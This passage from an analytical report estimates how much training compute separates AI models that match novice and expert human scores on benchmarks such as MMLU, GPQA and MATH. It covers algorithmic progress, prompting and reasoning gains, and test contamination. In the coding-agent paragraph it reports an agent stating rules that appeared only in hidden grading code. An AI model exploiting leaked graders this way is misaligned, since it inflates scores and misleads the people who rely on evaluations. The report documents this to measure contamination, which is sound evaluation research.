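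The researchers got this figure by collecting hundreds of language models and fitting a formula that predicts performance from training compute and release date. They attributed any improvement over time that compute can't explain to better methods. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. One of the researchers later conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that this is false, and cited an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth could be up to nine times slower.

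*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the rate at about sixfold a year. The researchers combined 38 tests into a single capability score for each model and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. They estimated k from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Once k is fixed, each model's capability and compute give its b. Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

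e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family than in the other two, so using its k attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. The uncertainty intervals for the three families together span 1 to 50. The central estimate rises from 6 to 9 if the calculation follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones.

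MIRI's technical governance team used a more direct approach and got a much higher rate. For each level of an index that averages many tests, the team looked for models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fitted a line to those models' training compute over time to estimate how much the compute required for that level fell each year. The weighted average across levels was about 60-fold a year (1.76 orders of magnitude), and the median was 16-fold. For the following year, the team expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

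### Why the estimates differ

MIRI measured how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists, which is easier than reaching it first. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 8-month estimate also covers only pretraining, whereas MIRI's models benefited from better post-training. With all training compute included, Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

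Fitting a separate trend line for each capability level is also unreliable, because few models have both a known training compute and a score near that level. Epoch AI reports that such lines have sometimes implied a 30,000-fold fall in required compute in a single year. Developers may tune newer models to popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

The most serious problem for all three estimates may be that the gain from a method depends on how much compute the developer spends. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 8-month research implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models and reverted one innovation at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model tracks word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor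 of 2. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes combined gave a gain of only 7.9.

Two changes helped more at larger scale. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer. The second was training models on more text relative to their size, which developers adopted after a 2022 paper showed that their models were too large for their data. Extrapolated to the compute that leading developers used in 2023, the gain was 352-fold from the transformer and 3.7-fold from the second change. On a logarithmic scale, the two together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

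So some of the measured progress may come from old methods that help more as compute grows. Training compute for notable models rose about fourfold a year, so a gain that grows with compute looks like a steady stream of new methods. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale the conclusion is about, and left out better data and post-training.

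### The effective width on MMLU

To turn a raw width into an effective one, add the progress in methods between the two models that mark its ends:

effective width = raw width + rate × years

where the rate is in OOMs a year. MMLU's raw width is about 2.4 OOMs, and 2.8 years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | OOMs per year | Added over 2.8 years | Effective width (OOMs) |
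|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| MMLU scores at equal compute | 2× to 5× | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 2.0 | 3.2 to 4.4 |
| Models that set capability records | 6× | 0.78 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI's guess for all training | 10× | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Catching up to a known level | about 60× | 1.76 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

The second row comes from a comparison on MMLU itself. Epoch AI observed that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, scored substantially higher than GPT-3 despite similar training compute. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to work out how much extra compute GPT-3 would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, and spread that gain over the years between the two models.

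The last row fits this case poorly because no public model had reached that level when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so there was nothing to catch up with. The pretraining estimate is the most suitable because OpenAI measured GPT-4's 86.4% before post-training, but even that estimate's uncertainty interval puts the effective width anywhere from 2.9 to 7.5 OOMs.

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues allows a rough check. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the 352-fold gain over the LSTM has to be divided out of their 3,360-fold total. That leaves a factor of 9.5, or 1.0 OOM, for an effective width of 3.4 OOM. They left better data (worth up to 3 times) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.68 times) out of the total because the figures were so uncertain. Including both raises the width to as much as 4.1 OOM.

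*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described non-expert, draws on the same experiments and gives a lower figure. It compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matched it seven years later for $73, a 600-fold drop in price. The post roughly divides this drop into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for using the hardware better, 5 for learning algorithms and 8 for data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed, by a factor of 40 in total, or 1.7 a year. At that rate the effective MMLU width would be 3.0 OOMs. However, GPT-2 is a very weak model by today's standards, so gains that grow with scale would hardly appear in this comparison.

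GPQA Diamond offers another way to test the rates. The slope of the curve put the recruited PhDs' score 3.7 OOMs above chance, but the models at the two ends, Llama 2-70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were only 1.6 OOMs apart in raw compute and 1.6 years apart. Better methods would have to cover the remaining 2.1 OOMs, so the needed gain is 1.3 OOMs, or 20-fold, a year. That is the rate MIRI expected for catching up, and OpenAI's o1 had passed the PhDs five months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The match with MIRI's rate is partly luck, since a fourfold yearly gain would be enough at the lower end of the uncertainty in the slope.

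### The compute-equivalent gain

Yearly rates cannot show how much a particular prompt or tool matters. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such methods, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve a model's score as much as the method does. The calculation has four steps:

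1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the method.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

On MMLU, a straight line through the GPT-3 models' scores reached the crowd workers' level at 8 × 10^22 FLOP with five worked examples in the prompt and at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP without them. The examples therefore had a gain there of 1.4 / 0.8, or about 1.75, which lowered the novice crossing by a quarter of an OOM.

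The third step is usually the hardest, because it needs a scaling curve for models without the method. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they often estimated only a lower bound. If a small model with the method beats a larger one without it, the gain must be at least the ratio of the two models' compute. Google's Minerva with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1% on MATH, while PaLM with 540 billion scored 8.8%. Google had trained all sizes of PaLM on the same amount of text, so the extra training on mathematical web pages and papers gave a gain of more than 67 (540 / 8).

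The table lists some of the 2023 estimates. They describe models of that period and are now mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | None |
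| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | None |
| A second model choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on word problems | 200 times |
| An agent program that tests and revises its own code | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned mathematical text | Over 67 on mathematics | None |
| The same, with a majority vote over many solutions | Over 2,000 on mathematics | Over 64 times |
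| Fine-tuning on human feedback | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | None |

Most of the methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically used under 1% of the original training compute, although fine-tuning on mathematical text used about 10%. The methods can achieve such large gains with so little compute because they are narrow. A model that learns to use a calculator improves at arithmetic, while one trained with 20 times the compute improves at almost everything. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual figures, and they found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models.

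A method changes the compute width only if its gain differs between the two crossing points. If g_N is the gain at the novice crossing and g_E the gain at the expert crossing, the new width is

W′ = W + log10(g_N) − log10(g_E)

If the gain is 2x at the novice end and 20x at the expert end, the width shrinks by 1 OOM. That pattern may be common, since step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. On MMLU, worked examples raised Davinci's score by about 6 points but did not improve the scores of the smaller GPT-3 models. The gain can instead be smaller at the expert end when scores there are near the test's ceiling, because no method has much room to raise them.

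Two models of similar strength can gain different amounts from the same method. Google's method of sampling 32 chains of reasoning raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by 6.0 points and GPT-4's by 3.1. At 5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, these gains are equivalent to about 16 times and 4 times as much compute.

The gains from different methods can't simply be multiplied, because the methods often fix the same weakness. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains would have overstated the combined shift in the curve by 0.4 orders of magnitude.

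### Practice questions, cleaner data and a second attempt

Fine-tuning on similar questions can move the crossing point, as UnifiedQA shows. With 11 billion parameters, it scored 48.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 with 175 billion. UnifiedQA was 14 points above the crowd workers, while the GPT-3 model closest to it in size scored near chance, 8 points below them.

The straight line from Curie to Davinci reaches UnifiedQA's score 0.3 OOMs past Davinci, at about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If UnifiedQA had been trained on as much text as GPT-3, it would have used 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 33 times less, which is a gain of 1.5 OOMs. This estimate is rough, because UnifiedQA started from a different model trained on a different amount of text. Still, a gain near that size is more than half of MMLU's raw width.

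Practice appeared to help even more on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues built AMPS, a large training set of practice problems with solutions. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on AMPS did about as well as a GPT-3 model with 13 billion that had not, so AMPS had about the same effect as a 130-fold increase in model size, or 2.1 OOMs.

However, both models scored only around 5%. At that level, the GPT-2 models gained 1.28 points per OOM of parameters, so a one-point difference in score is equivalent to 0.8 OOMs. Because small differences in score correspond to large ratios of parameters at the bottom of the curve, AMPS may not be equivalent to as large an increase in parameters for a model near the novice baseline of 40%.

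Meta's two 70-billion-parameter Llama models give a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI lists both at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, though it shows a calculation only for the earlier one. Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, scored 38% on GPQA Diamond, and Llama 3.1-70B, released that July, scored 45%. At 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, a 7-point gain would normally take 3.8 times as much compute, but Epoch AI's listed figure is the same for both models.

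At that pace, progress over a full year would be about 200-fold, which is not credible. Epoch AI's listed spreads for the two scores imply a standard error of about 4 points for the difference, so a good part of it could be noise. The gain also depends on the subject. The same pair differed by 17 points on the hardest MATH problems, which is a 10-fold gain on Epoch AI's trend for that benchmark. Still, the pair shows that a width based on one Llama could be more than half an OOM away from a width based on the other, even though their compute figures are identical.

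### Reasoning models

The largest departure from the pretraining curve came from reasoning models, starting with o1 in September 2024. OpenAI added reinforcement learning to o1's training, and the model also uses far more computation per question than its predecessor.

Prompting and fine-tuning add little to a model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models took under 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Their scores still rose steeply enough that o1 passed the recruited PhDs on GPQA Diamond about two years earlier than the pretraining trend implied.

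Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to the pretraining compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was a factor of about 9. Across GPQA, MATH Level 5 and the OTIS Mock AIME, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

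A gain of 9 seems small given the difference in scores. OpenAI reported 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1. At 12 points per OOM, the slope for all developers, that 26.7-point difference would take 2.2 OOMs, a gain of about 170. A gain of 9 is 0.95 OOMs, which implies that the GPT models improved by around 28 points per OOM on this part of the curve. Epoch AI may have used slightly different scores, but that wouldn't explain the gap between 9 and 170.

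The choice of curve matters more than the measurement of o1. If the steeper slope held down to chance, the distance from chance to the PhDs' score would be about 1.6 orders of magnitude instead of 3.7. It probably doesn't hold that far, because a sigmoid flattens near its floor. But combining the width from one curve with the gain from another gives a meaningless result.

Epoch AI could also separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking in Anthropic's Claude models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning. It assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed, and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Scores on GPQA Diamond fit this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58% in Epoch AI's tests, and Vals AI measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 67.4%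 without extended reasoning, about 9 points higher, and 75% with it, about 8 points higher again.

*Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* disputes the emphasis on training. It treats reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make ever longer answers productive, which improves capabilities but greatly increases inference, the computation a model uses to produce an answer. In Epoch AI's tests, extended reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10- to 20-fold, and even with it switched off, the model wrote 2 to 3 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the gains Epoch AI attributes to better training could therefore come from longer answers.

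A crossing point on a scaling curve measures only training compute. If a model reaches the expert line by reasoning 20 times longer, the crossing point leaves out the extra compute used to run it. Two models can therefore have the same crossing point but very different running costs, if one needs a lot of extended reasoning and the other needs none.

The gains also varied by test. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and little or none on guessing where a photograph was taken or writing fiction. Mathematics benefited most, probably because a computer can check the answers, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Reasoning models have therefore probably done more to bring the expert crossing closer in mathematics and physics than in fields where a good answer is a matter of judgement.

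Measures based only on pretraining miss these improvements. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a curve of loss against compute would look the same whether or not a developer had built a reasoning model. Test scores do reflect such training. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that its combined index of test results rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and roughly links the faster rise to the arrival of reasoning models.

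At first, developers could scale up reasoning training with very little compute. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI noted that this compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, and calculated that a few more tenfold increases would match the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. A scaling curve for reasoning models has to include both pre-training and post-training compute, or it leaves out a growing part of the training.

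### Equal conditions for people and models

These gains make it unclear which version of a model to compare with people. The human baselines came from people with particular tools and time limits, and the models often worked under quite different conditions.

| Test | What people had | What models had |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Unknown | GPT-3: five worked examples, and one letter as the answer with no working |
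| GPQA | Non-experts: web search and over half an hour per question | In Epoch AI's tests: a request to think step by step, with no web search |
| MATH | Three minutes per problem, all calculations by hand | Minerva: up to 256 attempts and a majority vote |
| AIME | 12 minutes per question, no calculator | o4-mini: one attempt, with Python |

The test conditions were least fair to GPT-3, which had to choose a letter immediately, like a person answering a medical question without time to think. On MATH, the conditions favored the model, since Minerva could try each problem 256 times while the students had three minutes.

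One reasonable rule is to give models whatever the people had. For GPQA's non-experts, that would mean a search engine, and for the MATH students, room for written working but no calculator. The rule is simple to apply to tools but doesn't work for time, because a minute of human thought has no obvious equivalent in tokens. Web search could also help a model more than it helped the non-experts, because GPQA's answers have since been published online.

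Another option is to let the model spend as much on each question as the human answer cost. GPQA's specialists earned almost $100 an hour and spent about 15 minutes on each question, so a model would get about $25 per answer for reasoning, repeated attempts and tools. This comparison suits an employer choosing between a person and a model. It is less useful for tracking training compute, because $25 buys more computation every year, so the crossing point would move even if nobody trained a new model.

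When estimating the width, it matters most that the models at both ends are treated alike. MMLU's raw width mostly meets this standard, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both given five worked examples. By the estimates above, comparing GPT-3 with a bare prompt to Gemini Ultra with 32 chains of reasoning would understate the width by about 1.4 OOMs, because the bare prompt would raise the novice crossing by about 0.2 OOMs and the chains would lower the expert crossing by about 1.2.

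Someone worried about dangerous capabilities should instead use the strongest methods available, since people who misuse a model will not restrict themselves to the conditions of a fair test. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches capabilities they consider hazardous. Their survey gives a rough idea of its size. If inexpensive methods discovered after release improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, a developer would have to introduce protective measures 0.7 to 1.3 OOMs below the measured expert crossing to have them in place before a model can match an expert.

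## Test questions in the training data

A model can score higher on a test because its training data contained the questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination. Better prompts and extra training can also raise its score, by making it better at that kind of task. Both let a model reach a human baseline with less training compute, but a gain from contamination disappears on new questions.

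### How test questions get in

Developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can read most well-known tests. Students gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources, so many were on the web before MMLU existed. MATH's problems come from competitions with public archives. Publishing a test puts more copies online. According to *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), exposure to popular tests builds up through repeated fine-tuning, mixed datasets and mirror sites, even when little leaks into the training data as a whole.

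Test questions can leak into training data as exact copies, as paraphrases, or as answers alone. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of exact copies by training pairs of models on the same text and adding questions from MMLU and other tests, up to 256 times each, for only one model in each pair. On three of the tests, a single copy of each question among 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on the copied questions. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests hardly improved and sometimes fell. The models with 8 billion parameters memorized questions after fewer copies than those with 1 billion. Adding more ordinary text weakened the effect, and the models forgot questions that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

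Studies conflict on whether training on paraphrased test questions helps a model answer the originals. A Hubble model trained on paraphrased MMLU questions could not answer the originals, but *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reported that models trained on reworded questions reached GPT-4's level on MMLU. The results probably differ because Hubble's paraphrases were scattered among 100 billion tokens of other text, while the earlier models were trained on the reworded questions directly.

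A small amount of test data added late in training can raise a model's scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared versions of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B. One was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete tests. The second version averaged 53.3% on those tests, against 42.5% for the first, and scored 40.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 21.7%. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 60.0% on the AIME, so the much larger clean dataset raised that score more than the copied tests did.

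### Searching for leaked questions

The simplest check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and found about 0.6% of MMLU and about 21% of DROP, a reading test, in the pretraining data. But GPT-4's DROP score was practically the same without the leaked questions. On the professional exams, GPT-4 did worse on leaked questions about as often as it did better.

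Outsiders can rarely search the training data for text that matches test questions, because developers seldom share the data. Such a search also misses paraphrases, and it can wrongly flag two different multiple-choice questions as a match because their options are similar.

Outsiders can instead test whether a model remembers the wording, for example by hiding a wrong answer option and asking the model to supply it. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that gets it right has probably seen the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* compared this probe with text overlap on 513 MMLU questions. Text overlap flagged 13.8%, and the probe flagged an average of 72.5% across six models, probably including some lucky guesses. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar probe on Gemini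 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly far less often on newly generated questions than on established tests, but the researchers suspected that patterns in some of the new questions helped the models guess.

Another test is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem sample of MATH, correctly reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them. Given only the first 40%, it still completed 39.2%, which is too many to explain by chance.

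Light contamination is much harder to detect than heavy contamination. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tried several detectors on the Hubble models. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on MMLU questions that had appeared once in training, and 0.97 or higher on questions that had appeared at least 64 times.

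### Twin tests

The most convincing way to measure inflation is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

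Three checks compared the new problems with those in GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
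| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | −5.4 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Small open models lost the most accuracy, and the leading models of the time lost almost none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Some developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, without training on the test itself.

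MMLU has no matched test of this quality. For *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a replacement from exam questions on more than a thousand websites. They reworded each question, shuffled the options, and in half the questions replaced one option with "None of the other choices". GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the replacement. The 14.6-point drop should not be attributed entirely to contamination, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions.

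In their tests of the separate changes, rewording and shuffling alone lowered scores on the replacement questions, which the models were less likely to have memorized, by 1.9 points for GPT-4o, 2.5 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for a small Llama model. So perhaps 2 of the 7.0 points that the six models in the 513-question study lost on average when MMLU questions were reworded came from the rewording itself. The remaining 5 points are consistent with that study's estimate that contamination added 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area.

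MMLU-CF can also reveal future leaks. Half of its 20,000 questions are public and half are secret, and at release nearly every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other. If a later model does much better on the public half, its developer has probably trained it on those questions.

### Problems newer than the model

Competitions supply new problems every year, and a model can't have memorized a problem that did not exist when its training ended. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares Microsoft's Phi-4 with rival models on 78 questions from US contests held in November 2024, after the company had finalized all of Phi-4's training data.

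In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran models on each competition within hours or days of its release. To look for past contamination, they compared scores on the 2024 AIME, which was widely available online, with scores on the 2025 AIME. Because the exams differed in difficulty, they used human results to work out which 2024 score corresponded to each 2025 score. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 exam than this conversion predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher.

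The same comparison for HMMT, a less famous university-run contest, showed a much smaller gap. New exams can also overlap with material online. Eight problems on the 2025 AIME closely resembled problems found online, though most of the eight were easy.

Proof problems show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared scores on problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Scores were higher on the older problems, by 1.01 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.44 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1. All three models had this gap on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but it disappeared or reversed on some other contests. Only 20% of the problems were newer than Gemini's cutoff, so differences in difficulty could account for part of its gap.

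### Leaks in the open models of 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the clearest evidence so far of whole test sets in pretraining data. In November 2026, its researchers gave four open models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with options and correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if its whole text and answer matched the test.

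| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| GPQA (main set) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 tests. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points, Hy3 lost 1.3 and MiMo lost 5.0. Baidu's ERNIE lost 16.6 and fell from first place to last.

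Marking all leaked questions wrong overcorrects, because a model could have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K, it cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions outside the leaked set, so its true score could be near 86%, which would put the inflation near 5 points rather than 74. The 86% estimate may be too high, since ERNIE could have memorized some of the remaining questions too loosely for an exact match to catch.

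Dropping leaked questions also skews the score if they are harder or easier than the rest. Wei, Li and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant a few test questions in the training data at known rates. Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate a memorization detector. The developer can then discount each correct answer by the probability that the model memorized it, and use a second model to estimate whether the answer would have been right anyway.

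Coding agents have similar problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested agents on 89 familiar programming tasks with slightly changed requirements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, but that can't explain why, on 9 of 63 tasks from a different test, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading code. Its predecessor did so on one.

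### The effect on the crossing points

If contamination adds d points to every model's score, the effect is the same as setting both human baselines d points too low. On a straight curve, models then match the novice and the expert d / slope OOMs too early, and the compute gap between the two stays the same. The 5 points estimated for MMLU would make each match come about 0.3 OOMs early at a slope of 15 points per OOM, and a full OOM early at 5 points per OOM, the slope between the two larger Llama 3.1 models.

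The inflation is rarely the same for every model, though. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the answers and would get a share p of all questions right without help. Memorization only matters on questions it would have missed, so its score is

p′ = p + m × (1 − p)

Suppose memorizing test questions corrects a share m of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong. If m is the same for all models, weaker models gain more accuracy because they have more wrong answers to correct. This multiplies the slope of the curve by 1 − m and widens the compute gap between matching a novice and matching an expert. If m rises with model size, the curve can become steeper, which narrows the gap.

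In controlled experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies of test questions in their training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near zero up to about 10 copies and jumped close to the maximum at about 100, but fell back to zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

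They also fitted scaling laws to the models' loss on the test. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than the fitted curve would ever reach on clean data, so no amount of training compute on clean data would have matched it. But these models were tiny. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. The same share of Llama 3.1 405B's training data would take more than 200,000 copies, although a model that size would need a smaller share for the same effect.

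The measured gaps on GSM1k are in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3 70B took 1.04 orders of magnitude more compute than training Llama 3 8B. GSM8K has no pair of human baselines like MMLU's, so this section uses scores of 60% and 80% as illustrative thresholds.

| | GSM8K (leaked) | GSM1k (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 8B to 70B (points) | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| Slope (points per OOM) | 30.3 | 34.4 |
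| 60% crossing, OOMs above the 8B model | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 80% crossing, OOMs above the 8B model | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Width between the two lines (OOMs) | 0.66 | 0.58 |

On the old test, the lower crossing comes 0.12 OOMs too early and the upper one 0.04 too early, so the width between them is about 14% too large. The evidence for a difference between the two models is modest, at 4.3 points with a standard error of about 2.5. The difference was 4.7 points with a different prompt, but those runs used the same questions.

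Contamination distorts the results much more when the novice baseline is close to chance. On MMLU, a model that had memorized the answers to 13% of the questions and guessed on the rest would match the crowd workers' 34.5%. The next table applies the formula for p′ to the toy sigmoid, using MMLU's two baselines.

| Share of answers memorized | Novice crossing | Expert crossing | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
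| 3% by every model | 0.3 OOMs earlier | under 0.1 earlier | 0.3 wider |
| 10% by every model | 1.9 OOMs earlier | 0.2 earlier | 1.8 wider |
| None at the novice end, 10% at the expert end | unchanged | 0.2 earlier | 0.2 narrower |

Contamination probably had little effect on MMLU's published compute gap between novice and expert. The 0.6% of questions that OpenAI found in GPT-4's training data could have added less than 0.1 points to its score of 86.4%, unless paraphrases added more. Contamination is now a greater risk for GPQA. If a model had memorized 34.6% of the Diamond answers, the share that ERNIE reproduced from the main set, it could match the recruited PhDs' 69.7% with a true score of 54%. At 12 points per order of magnitude of training compute, it would appear to reach expert level 1.3 orders of magnitude too early.

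### Small gaps at the frontier, and human practice

Contamination doesn't account for the progress of the strongest models. On GSM1k, the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well as on the original test. This may be because leading developers filter their data more carefully, or because strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not the test leaked. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no inflation, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Balunovic and colleagues found that reasoning models' ability on old competitions carried over to new ones. GPT-5 missed only one question on an LSAT released after its training data ended.

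People also practise on old questions. LSAT candidates work through past exams, and AIME entrants train on the same archives that developers collect. Their scores already include the benefit of practice, so a model trained on old competition problems has no unfair advantage over them on a new exam, though it does if the test consists of those old problems.

Some MMLU questions come from exam practice material. The exam candidates behind MMLU's expert estimate may have studied that material, but the crowd workers who served as its novices probably had not. Training on practice questions therefore gives a model an advantage over the novices that the experts may already have had.

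## One capability scale for humans and models

No single test covers the whole range of ability. MMLU is now too easy to distinguish between the best models, and GPQA Diamond was so hard for non-experts that they scored below chance. A latent capability scale avoids both problems by placing many tests, and all the people and models that took them, on one line. Researchers can compare a crowd worker who took only MMLU with a physicist who took only GPQA because some models took both tests. They can then convert the distance between the two people into training compute.

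### Item response theory

Examiners had this problem long before AI. If one pupil gets 70% on an easy paper and another gets 70% on a hard one, the second is probably better, but the percentages don't show by how much. Item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods from educational testing, explains each answer by the ability of the person and the properties of the question. Nguyen and colleagues use the standard version for multiple-choice questions, in which the chance of a correct answer is

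P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and c is the chance that someone with very little ability picks the right option. The slope a measures how sharply the question separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. The 1.7 is a historical convention.

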